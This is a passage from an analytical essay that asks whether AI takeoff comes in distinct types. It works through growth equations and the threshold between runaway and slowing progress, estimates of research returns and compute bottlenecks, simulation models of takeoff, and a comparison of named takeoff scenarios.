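| 13 orders of magnitude | About 190 | About 30 | About 9.5 |

The slowest process takes only 26 percent longer than the fastest to grow tenfold, so anyone with rough data could mistake one for the other. It takes twice as long to grow a thousandfold, and twenty times as long to grow by 13 orders of magnitude, the upper end of what Forethought thinks software might add. At *p* = 1.1 the singularity comes at 10 time units, so all growth beyond those 13 orders of magnitude would have to happen in the last half unit.

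So the types become distinct only over a long range of growth, which makes the amount of room for growth as important as the exponent. If AI software could improve only a thousandfold before reaching a limit, a takeoff above the threshold and one slightly below it would look like fast and slow versions of the same process.

The constant *k* matters too, and it has no threshold. Suppose the *p* = 0.9 process has a *k* of 10, perhaps because its developer has far more chips. It makes a thousandfold gain in one time unit, while the *p* = 1.1 process with a *k* of 1 needs five. The "runaway" process doesn't catch up until nine units have passed, when both have improved ten-billionfold. Ord adds that a constant speed-up could be dangerous even if the curve kept the same shape.

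### Faster than exponential without a singularity

If the rate of improvement is *k* × *A*^*p*, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this isn't true of every growth equation. If the rate is *A* × log *A*, then *A* grows doubly exponentially (its logarithm grows exponentially). It eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, yet is finite on every date. AI research might work like this if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, although closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

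In smooth equations, growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in finite time occurs only in a narrow range of cases. The range is much wider if improvement comes in discrete generations, as it does when a developer has to train one model before that model can help build the next.

Suppose that a new AI appears every three months, that the first has a capability of 2, and that each generation adds the square of the current capability. The successive values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after fifteen months, more than 10 trillion. The smooth version of the same rule, with *p* = 2, reaches infinity in half a generation, about six weeks, before the first successor appears. When generations have a fixed length, no rule for the gains can produce a singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

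A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If successive generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs. If each takes half as long as the one before, as in the fastest version of the industrial explosion, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and capability grows without limit over successive generations. With fast enough generations, even adding a fixed amount of capability each time would produce a singularity.

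Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described a case of this kind in 1985. If AI does all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of speed lets it work twice as fast, which halves the time until the next doubling.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. They range from seconds, when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, to months for a better training method and decades for a successor to today's chip-printing machines. The quickest feedback loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. On this view, strong feedback usually produces growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

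This weakens the most dramatic version of the claim that takeoff has real types. Whether each generation gains proportionally more than the last still depends on the returns to research. But whether growth is finite or infinite depends on how short a generation can become, which the usual equation leaves out.

### Finite limits

Ord's classes describe what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, and no real takeoff will get that far. Intelligence may have a ceiling, and a takeoff could stop long before reaching it. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible use of that chip. Training data may also lack the information an AI needs for some skills, particularly those that people can't put into words.

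If each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, Ord expects a finite explosion to go through several phases:

0. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
1. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so the growth rate climbs and progress is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
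3. Capability nears its ceiling and levels off.

The same takeoff would then count as exponential, faster than exponential, exponential again and finally S-shaped, depending on when someone looked at it. These differences in behaviour are between phases of one takeoff. Separate takeoffs could still differ in how long each phase lasts, but there is no obvious reason for those lengths to fall into groups.

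People living through a takeoff would also find it hard to tell which kind it was. Suppose AI capability grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This looks like the approach to a singularity under the standard equation, but it also fits a monthly rate that just keeps rising by 10 percentage points. In that case *A* grows roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), which is faster than any exponential but never infinite. Ord argues that measuring returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless the form of the equation is already known, because weak returns at one level may be followed by strong returns at the next. He recommends tracking generation times as well, and suggests that governments might require leading developers to report them.

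### Dependence on the measure

Whether growth looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure, as chess ratings show. An Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength determines the odds of winning. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so it is equally correct to say that their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially.

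Some changes of measure preserve the threshold at *p* = 1. If a new measure of capability is the square of the old one, a *p* of 1.1 becomes 1.05 and a *p* of 0.9 becomes 0.95. Both move closer to the threshold, but neither crosses it. Taking a logarithm can remove the distinction between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth, since growth that is doubly exponential on the original scale is only exponential on the logarithmic one. It doesn't change whether a singularity occurs, because if a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

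That rule fails when an infinite value on one measure corresponds to a finite value on another. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. As the AI's accuracy approaches 100 percent, this time goes to infinity, although the AI has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Similarly, METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, could become infinite while the AI still lacked creativity or needed far more examples than a person to learn something new.

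Efficiency, the *A* of the research equation, may be another such measure. Ord points out that the equation describes a growing number of AI workers of fixed ability, so "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name than "intelligence explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also try to make their successors smarter. But unlimited computing might not be enough for today's kinds of AI to do well in fields where nobody can automatically check an answer's quality.

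### Estimates of *r*

Whether AI research is above the threshold is an empirical question, and in 2025 there was some evidence that it was. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated AI research.

In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the research group Epoch AI made new estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers to measure research input and improvements in software efficiency to measure output. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and included values on both sides of the threshold.

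Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* for language models using OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025 as the measure of input. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year, computing at about 1.3, and software efficiency at about 1.1, or threefold a year. They gave computing a weight of 0.67 because it accounted for about two-thirds of research spending. Total input therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15, and *r* is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. This is slightly below the threshold, whereas their estimate for language models based on counting papers was above it.

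Both measures of input have serious problems. Papers on language leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which owe a lot to work on computer vision. OpenAI's inputs leave out the academic research that its staff also use. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise *r*. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress and had to assume that it was constant, though reasoning models may have sped it up.

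They also doubt the equation. It puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative in which the current quality of the software limits how much adding researchers can help, but it is harder to estimate. It also isn't clear how to count smarter researchers. If being twice as smart is worth more than having twice as many colleagues, *r* could be much higher than these estimates. But intelligence has probably also grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

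### Compute as a bottleneck

These estimates of *r* describe a period when researchers and computing grew together. In a software explosion, AI labour would grow very fast while the number of chips stayed nearly fixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) therefore gives two conditions for an explosion. AI must improve itself faster than ideas get harder to find, and labour must substitute for computing power in research.

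The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily researchers can replace chips. When σ is above 1, more researchers can largely make up for a lack of chips. When it is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually limits research, however many researchers there are. Suppose that researchers and chips matter equally at the start, and that AI multiplies the number of researchers by a million while the number of chips stays the same. If σ is 2, total research input grows about 250,000-fold. If σ is 1, it grows a thousandfold. If σ is 0.5, it only about doubles, and adding still more researchers barely increases it.

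With σ below 1 and a fixed supply of chips, the feedback loop dies out whatever the original *r*. Ho and Whitfill also consider the case where σ is exactly 1. Labour then has only about a third of the influence on research, so they divide their estimates of *r* by three, which puts all of them below 1. The figure of 0.96 becomes about 0.32. They think computing's share could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75, so the original *r* would have to exceed a threshold between 2.4 and 4 for progress to accelerate on fixed chips.

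How seriously to take this depends on how much good researchers can do with scarce chips. If testing ideas requires large experiments, a million brilliant AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. But better researchers may choose and design their experiments more carefully, and find ways to test ideas on small models. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by randomly assigning researchers computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. That seems much better than another regression on paper counts, though checking whether the discoveries work at the largest scale would still cost as much as training a leading model.

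### The sceptics of 2026

In September 2026, Naam divided AI self-improvement into five types. Type 1 makes human researchers more productive, Types 2 to 4 bring increasing autonomy but still face diminishing returns, and Type 5 is a runaway loop. Types 1 to 4 lie on a scale of autonomy with no obvious gaps, but the threshold in the growth equation separates Type 4 from Type 5. By Naam's estimate, the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for even full automation to cross that threshold.

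Some of Naam's evidence concerns how far automation has progressed. In the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models reached 80 percent success without human help on the company's internal research tasks only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. Benchmark results suggested a figure of about four hours for one of its recent models. Naam concedes that the tasks aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a sixteenfold difference is a good reason not to predict the date of full automation from a benchmark. The difference is only weak evidence about λ or β, however, because the models could take another five years to work unaided and the loop might still run away once they did.

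Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* bears more directly on the exponent. It argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster but does little to help them solve harder problems, and that the gains may stop altogether. This corresponds to a low λ in the equation. If β is 0.5 and λ is only 0.1, *r* is 0.2, one fifth of the threshold of 1.

But a laboratory has many experiments to run, so it could benefit from more agents even if a thousand were barely better than ten at any single puzzle. And many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents. Naam agrees that there are few experiments so far and that new results could change the conclusion.

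In a related argument, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up, but that each further unit of progress has cost more in research spending. Using a model of self-improvement, they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out by itself, since ideas also get harder to find in the example with *p* = 1.1. The outcome depends on whether β is larger than λ, and the cost of progress can rise in either case.

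On the other side, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is a lot like mathematics, which AI has suddenly become so good at. In both, answers can be checked, and persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields help a lot. Patel adds that automated researchers work about ten times as fast as people and never stop, so each would do about fifty times as much work in a week. The point about speed is mostly an argument about *k*. A fifty-fold increase in labour makes a takeoff much faster without changing the exponent, and the chips may not keep up. Still, one researcher working fifty times as fast has an advantage over fifty researchers, who would duplicate some of each other's work.

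In September, Naam also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay, reports METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It also reports the objection that the company's spending on computing had grown even faster. If that spending explains the speed-up, *C* has risen and the exponent could still be below 1.

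### One curve or several in economic history

Economic history might show whether growth has changed type before, but economists disagree about how to read it. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to *p* = 2, and makes farming and industry parts of a single accelerating curve. Robin Hanson describes a series of separate exponential modes (foraging, farming and industry), each much faster than the last, with fairly quick transitions between them. If Hanson is right, there are precedents for a jump from one steady rate to another. It is hard to tell from the records which view is correct, because a few exponentials joined end to end look much like one hyperbola when the early figures are rough guesses. Recent decades don't fit Kremer's curve, since population growth has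 slowed as people have become richer and had fewer children. But AI could restore the old feedback, because a richer economy can build more AI workers.

### A sharp threshold with cases on both sides

On the first test, several traits go together on each side of the threshold, so knowing one would tell us the others. If *p* is above 1 with a fixed supply of chips, growth speeds up over time, continues without more hardware, and eventually overtakes every process below the threshold. Speed in the early years is an exception because it depends as much on *k* as on *p*.

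The second test, whether intermediate cases are rare, depends on how much growth is possible. For a thousandfold gain, any *p* between about 0.82 and 1.23 gives a takeoff that takes between half and twice as long as exponential growth would. Most of the values discussed here lie in that range, so intermediate takeoffs would be common. For a gain of 13 orders of magnitude, the range narrows to between about 0.96 and 1.05. If AI software can improve that much, a takeoff is more likely to be clearly one kind or the other. But estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1, so AI research could quite possibly still lie in the narrower range.

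The threshold does better on the third test than any boundary based on speed. Squaring the measure of capability doesn't move the threshold, and even taking logarithms doesn't change whether a singularity occurs. But growth that is faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another, and a narrow measure such as reliability can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening.

There is also a clear mechanism, as the fourth test requires. Each gain in software adds researchers and uses up ideas, and the balance between the two determines whether the next gain comes sooner or later. This is the same mechanism as in uranium, and it has the same weakness. λ and β can take any values, and nothing in the equation keeps them from being equal or nearly equal.

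## Simulated takeoffs

To know how many takeoffs would end up near an equation's threshold, we would need a sample of takeoffs, and the nearest thing to one is a set of simulations. A forecaster writes down equations for AI progress, then runs the model thousands of times, drawing random values for the uncertain settings each time. If takeoff comes in real types, the runs might fall into separate groups.

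### Three clusters and an empty cell

A short post on LessWrong suggests about three main clusters to look for, which differ in what happens before and after AI does most AI research. In a sudden explosion, AI does little of importance beforehand and then improves extremely fast. In an explosion after a boom, AI improves just as fast but has already changed the economy significantly. In lasting slowness, AI changes the economy but its progress never explodes, perhaps for lack of computing power.

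The author thinks progress is unlikely to stay slow, because AI workers are cheap to copy once trained and would find easy ideas that people had missed. If it did stay slow, that would be the most likely route to a world with several competing AI powers, since an explosion would turn a small lead into a large one.

Two yes/no questions produce these clusters, but they also produce a fourth combination that the post leaves out:

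| | AI had already changed the economy a lot | AI had changed the economy little |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress then explodes** | Explosion after a boom | Sudden explosion |
| **Progress doesn't explode** | Lasting slowness | Not listed |

The fourth combination is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. With both kinds, takeoff is gradual and lasts decades. AI could then take over research inside a few companies without causing an intelligence explosion, while most other firms have barely begun to use it.

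It may even be fairly likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blog's author gives a 50 percent chance that more than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The same post treats self-improvement as a separate question, and says it could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical". If an explosion were also a 50 percent chance, and the two were independent, there would be a 25 percent chance of slow adoption without an explosion. The true figure could be higher, because a superintelligent AI might speed up its own adoption, so slow adoption and slow progress would tend to go together. (It could also be lower, since AI might change the economy a lot while doing far fewer than half of those jobs.)

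### Models that include the economy

Most simulations of takeoff don't include an economy, so they can only address whether progress explodes. Davidson's 2023 model does include one. According to the AI Futures Project, the model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates the increase in effective compute needed to go from AI that can do 20 percent of them to AI that can do them all.

This setting largely determines how much AI does before it can do everything. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If AI needs ten times as much compute to do all tasks as to do the first 20 percent, the transition takes a year, and the economy has little time to change. If it needs 100,000 times as much, the transition takes five years, or somewhat less once AI starts to help with the research. In this model, a sudden explosion and an explosion after a boom are therefore opposite ends of one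 range.

Epoch AI's model GATE estimates the computing requirement in the same way, and also lets economic growth feed back into AI progress. With its median settings, it predicts human-level AI in 2034. Davidson's model originally predicted it around 2040, but updating the model for the faster growth in computing and algorithms since then moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson built on a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of that forecast's assumptions held up, but that its date was also too late, by about twenty years.

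Neither model is claimed to work well for the period after AI has fully automated AI research, so both are more useful for studying what comes before an explosion than for predicting whether one will happen.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model leaves out the economy but describes AI research in more detail. Its first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when AI's taste matches that of the best human, at which point it counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself past superintelligence and levels off at the limits of intelligence. The same formulas apply in all three stages, so the boundaries between them are milestones in one continuous process.

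Taste matters most in the later stages because a project that has automated its coding soon runs short of computing power for experiments. More code doesn't help much then, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. The model's default assumption is that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much from an experiment as the median researcher. On the same scale, an AI three times as far above the median would get 3.7³, or about 50 times as much, though nobody knows whether the scale holds that far beyond the human range.

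The fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research quicker than the last. Let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and let β again measure how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of chips and no further gains from coding,

rate of improvement in software = *k* × (software efficiency)^(1 + *m* − β)

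This has the same form as the growth equation in the last section, with *m* in place of λ. Growth runs away if *m* is greater than β.

With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. But successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of runs. In 17 percent of runs, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before, the median assumption in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*. If the run with median settings is also in the middle of the distribution, each doubling takes between 0.7 and 1.2 times as long as the one before in about a third of all runs.

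So a large share of runs are fairly close to the threshold. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at a ratio of 0.7, 30 months at 1, and 45 months at 1.2.

### Looking for two peaks

In December 2025, the model with Lifland's settings gave a 26 percent chance of getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under one year, and a 43 percent chance of getting there in under three. Lifland then raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. An AI project with vast labour could also choose research that needs less computing.

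These figures group takeoffs into three bins (under one year, one to three years, and longer), which are too few to show whether the durations have two peaks. For example, the 26 percent of runs that took under a year could all have taken about two months or all about eleven.

The median run took about five years. About 26 percent of runs ended in the first year, an average of 8.5 percent in each of the next two years, and an average of 3.5 percent in each of the two after that. On an ordinary scale, this looks like a single peak at the short end with a long tail. But the half of the runs that took longer than five years might form a second peak on a logarithmic scale. If they were spread evenly on that scale between 5 and 50 years, about 35 percent of all runs would last between 5 and 25 years, compared with 24 percent between 1 and 5 years, and these two ranges are equally wide on a logarithmic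 scale.

A comparison with the *AI 2027* takeoff model provides better evidence. The AI Futures Project describes the new model as less "binary" because it gives lower probabilities to very fast and very slow takeoffs. The old model assumed that the number of chips stayed fixed, so a run with weak feedback kept slowing down. In the new model, computing power keeps growing, so such a run can still reach superintelligence. Many runs without a taste-only singularity get there quickly. Part of the separation between fast and slow takeoffs in the old model therefore came from the assumption about chips.

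### The revisions of 2026

The group revised its forecasts several times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI had improved at coding faster than they expected, and Kokotajlo had also lowered the requirement for an Automated Coder from handling three-year coding tasks to handling one-year tasks.

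By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The model now also included the time developers need to train a new AI before they can benefit from better algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's argument about generation times.

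Halstead made two further adjustments by hand. The first was a maximum takeoff length for each run, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and unlimited. This stood in for the automation of chip production, which would make very long takeoffs unlikely. The second was a minimum length of six months, applied with 25 percent probability, to allow for delays the model might have missed.

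Both adjustments are reasonable ways to correct a forecast, but they also create peaks. If takeoff would otherwise last more than two years in 60 percent of runs, it now lasts exactly two years in a quarter of those, or 15 percent of all runs. There are also peaks at six months, five years and ten years. A graph of end dates would largely hide the peaks, because takeoff starts on a different date in each run. Someone who plotted the length of takeoff instead might mistake them for four types of takeoff.

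In November, the group shortened its forecasts much more sharply, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the modeled chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4 percent. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. thezvi puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

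One new method kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by about as much as METR estimated. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to have a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, because the typical run that reached 1.7 in November was growing faster than that.

Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but it makes the remaining runs more alike, just as selecting people over six feet tall produces a group of similar heights. A narrow range of outcomes after filtering therefore isn't evidence of a separate type. The small share of runs that matched also suggests a problem with the model, though the group couldn't say with confidence whether the problem was in the settings or the equations. In December 2025, Kokotajlo had already said that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than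 evidence about particular settings.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In 2025 Davidson and Houlden published a much simpler simulation, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on, so all further progress comes from software.

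Three settings drive the results:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once these systems are at work. It ranges from 2 to 32 times the recent pace, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, *r*, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates at first in about 60 percent of runs.
- The distance to the limits of software ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. As software approaches its limit, *r* falls and progress slows down.

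Davidson and Houlden draw each setting from a log-uniform distribution, which makes every doubling within its range equally likely. For example, an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

Davidson and Houlden find about a 57 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would happen within one year, and about an 18 percent chance of at least ten. A large share of their runs, 39 percent, therefore falls between three and ten years. They call this an intermediate view, between those who doubt that there will be an explosion and those who expect an extreme one.

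But the one-year results are almost the same as if each run's initial speed-up had stayed constant. In the model, software accounts for half of recent progress, so three years of total progress in one year requires software to improve at 6 times its recent pace. With a constant speed-up, 60 percent of runs would reach that pace. Ten years of progress requires 20 times the recent pace, which 17 percent would reach. The many intermediate results may therefore come mostly from the even spread of initial speed-ups.

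Feedback matters more over shorter periods. At a constant pace, 21 percent of runs would make three years' worth of progress in four months, and none would make ten years' worth. In the simulation, about 40 percent make at least three years' worth in that time, and about 10 percent make at least ten.

### How inputs create or hide a gap

If a model's inputs vary smoothly, its outputs usually do too, except when the equations greatly magnify small differences. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's efficiency takes four months, and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. Each run draws *b* from a log-uniform distribution between 0.5 and 2, so half the runs speed up and half slow down. Efficiency can double at most 40 times, an increase of about 12 orders of magnitude.

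| Measure | Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for ten doublings | Under 1 year | 21% |
| | 1 to 3 years | 27% |
| | 3 to 10 years | 17% |
| | Over 10 years | 35% |
| Doublings in the first two years | Fewer than 10 | 59% |
| | 10 to 39 | 4% |
| | 40 (the limit) | 37% |

The runs form a continuum when measured by time, with one peak at the short end. (The last group is large only because it stretches from 10 years to 341.) But they form two groups with almost nothing between them when measured by progress in two years. A run reaches the limit if *b* is below 5/6, because infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, and completes fewer than ten doublings if *b* is above 0.88. Only the narrow range between those values gives an intermediate result.

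Davidson and Houlden also measure progress over a fixed period, but their results don't divide in this way. One likely reason is that *r* falls throughout each run, so a process that starts to run away slows down well before it reaches its limit. The limit also varies from run to run, which spreads out the results of the runs that reach it.

An input with only a few options can create groups more directly. In one earlier version of the code for forecasting a superhuman coder, the length of task that AI can handle had a 45 percent chance of growing faster than exponentially, a 45 percent chance of growing exponentially and a 10 percent chance of growing slower. Each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last in the fast case and 10 percent more in the slow one. If the goal is 15 doublings away and the first takes six months, AI reaches it after 48 months in the fast case, 90 in the exponential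 case and 191 in the slow one. Variation in the other settings might blur these three groups into one. If they remained visible, they would only reflect the three options in the code.

The AI Futures Model replaces those options with a continuous setting. This avoids artificial groups, but the model's results still depend heavily on the setting. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

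Kwa's own model, which is intended for timelines rather than takeoff, has 8 settings instead of 33. Its assumptions rule out the kind of explosion the LessWrong post describes, because AI never automates quite all of the research and people have to do the rest. If AI has automated a share *f* of the tasks, research labour becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive, which is 2 times at 50 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Most runs still produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, so "lasting slowness" would be a poor description of them.

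### A test on published code

Davidson and Houlden have published their code, and Kwa has published a notebook, so a reader could look for groups directly:

1. Before running anything, choose the start and end of takeoff and decide how deep a dip must be to count as a gap. Halfway down from the lower peak would be a reasonable standard.
2. Run the model 10,000 times and record the length of every takeoff. Count the runs that never finish as a separate category, since leaving them out could remove an entire group.
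3. Plot the lengths on ordinary and logarithmic scales. Then plot the progress each run makes in a fixed period, such as two years.
4. If there are two peaks, replace every yes/no input and every short list of options with a smooth range. For example, Halstead's limits of two, five and ten years could become a continuous range from two years upwards. If a peak disappears, the input created it.
5. Repeat the runs with differently shaped inputs that have the same median, such as bell curves instead of log-uniform distributions. If the gap remains, it probably comes from the equations.

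A larger number of runs makes it easier to distinguish a real dip from chance. Kwa's graphs each show 40 runs. If these were divided into five equally likely bins, each would contain about 8, but chance would typically change that by 2 or 3, so a dip from 8 to 5 would mean very little. With 10,000 runs, each bin would contain about 2,000, and chance would typically change that by only 40.

### How the clusters fare

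The LessWrong post's clusters depend on a takeoff's economic effects and its later speed going together in certain ways. The AI Futures Model can't be used to test this because it doesn't model the economy. In its runs, though, early takeoffs are more likely to be fast. Among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35 percent have a ratio between successive doublings below the *AI 2027* median, compared with 17 percent of all runs. But the group built some of this link into the settings, and Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right, because a later takeoff would have far more computing power.

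Intermediate cases are common in both main simulations. Many runs of the AI Futures Model are close to the threshold, and 39 percent of Davidson and Houlden's runs are in the middle range, although that share depends heavily on the initial speed-up they assume. The example with 40 doublings shows the sharpest division, but measuring the same runs by time removes it.

Simulations support the idea that a mechanism separates types of takeoff. In them, research taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find for software progress to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. But real developers keep buying chips, and in the AI Futures Model this makes many takeoffs below that threshold about as short as some above it.

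## Named scenarios and expert opinion

Unlike simulation runs, which come from random draws, most of the takeoff scenarios people argue about come from writers who chose the details, named the result and defended it. The names suggest separate types, and the scenarios' defenders seem to form separate camps.

### Several traits in place of one label

In 2021 a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks set out the debate over AI risk as a network of linked questions. Its post *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes takeoff by four of them:

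- Will AI speed up its own improvement until progress is nearly vertical over a large range (an intelligence explosion)?
- Will ability jump around human level for some other reason, such as spare hardware that lets developers run the first human-level AI in huge numbers?
- How fast will the world economy grow afterwards?
- Will many projects have comparably powerful AI, or only a few?

The post applies these questions to four positions. Yudkowsky expects an explosion, a jump and a few dominant systems. Christiano expects an explosion without a jump, and many powerful systems. Hanson expects neither an explosion nor a jump, but thinks the economy will double every few weeks or months. A sceptic gives the same answers as Hanson, but expects each doubling to take years.

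Without the question about economic growth, the remaining three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations of answers, and the four positions fill three of them. Some of the other five are empty for a good reason. If there is a jump, one project will presumably reach it first, so a jump and widely shared ability rarely go together. But the post gives a reason to take one empty combination seriously. Even with smooth progress, high fixed costs could keep out competitors, and an explosion would then begin with only a few projects in the lead.

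Some of these answers depend on matters of degree. For scenarios without an explosion, the project planned to treat the economy's new growth rate as a continuous quantity, uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Hanson's and the sceptic's views are then two points on the same range. The chance of a jump depends partly on how many breakthroughs are still needed. With fewer than ten to go, the last one might carry AI most of the way to human level, while with 10 to 100, each is a small step. The cutoff at ten is arbitrary, and the project had not settled how to define a breakthrough.

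The post's example of "missing gears" is a better candidate for a real gap. Someone who has done 99 percent of the work of copying a human brain into a computer presumably has far less than 99 percent of a brain's abilities. If human-level AI depends on a missing part in the same way, a jump is likely no matter how many smaller advances come before it.

A participant in the discussion of *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term* listed six distinctions. Two are how long it takes to get from the first transformative AI to superhuman AI, and from AI's first huge effects on the world to very superhuman AI. The others are whether software alone can drive an explosion, whether progress comes in many small steps or a few large ones, whether progress is predictable, and whether developers can build models at every level between weak and strong. Progress in small steps can still be unpredictable, because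 the steps may arrive at an irregular rate.

The participant thought these properties were correlated, partly because a short takeoff leaves little time for economic effects. Another reason was that an explosion that needs better hardware would take longer and have more economic impact along the way. With short timelines and a software-only explosion, the participant didn't expect the world economy to grow 25 percent a year before AI was very superhuman.

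Correlated traits can look like types when they are recorded as yes/no answers. Suppose four traits each follow a bell curve, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and we answer "yes" whenever a trait is above its average. This population has no gaps. Yet 20 percent of cases are "yes" on all four traits and 20 percent are "no" on all four, while each of the other fourteen combinations gets between 3 and 5 percent. A reader who saw only the yes/no answers might well conclude that there were two types and some exceptions.

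### Five names and sixteen combinations

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, sorts named scenarios by four yes/no traits:

| Scenario | Big changes in the world before AI reaches a critical level | Intelligence explosion | Discontinuity | One project gains a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes | No | No |
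| Kokotajlo's scenario | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hanson's slow takeoff | Yes | No? | No | No |
| Drexler's AI services | Yes | No? | No | No? |

(The last row refers to Eric Drexler's idea that AI will be a large collection of services. On Rice's tentative reading, these improve one another as a whole, without any single AI that improves itself.)

Four yes/no traits allow 16 combinations. The table's five rows cover only four of them, because Hanson's and Drexler's answers match. The question marks are Rice's own. Rice was unsure how Hanson's scenario differs from Christiano's, since Hanson accepts that an economy based on AI would grow faster than today's. The table covers three to five combinations, depending on how the three doubtful answers are settled. Rice also notes that Kokotajlo's row needs splitting, because Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind.

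Four of the empty combinations are close to contradictory because they have a discontinuity without a decisive lead. Rice defines a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much more advanced AI than everyone else combined, which nearly amounts to a decisive lead. The definitions allow the other eight empty combinations.

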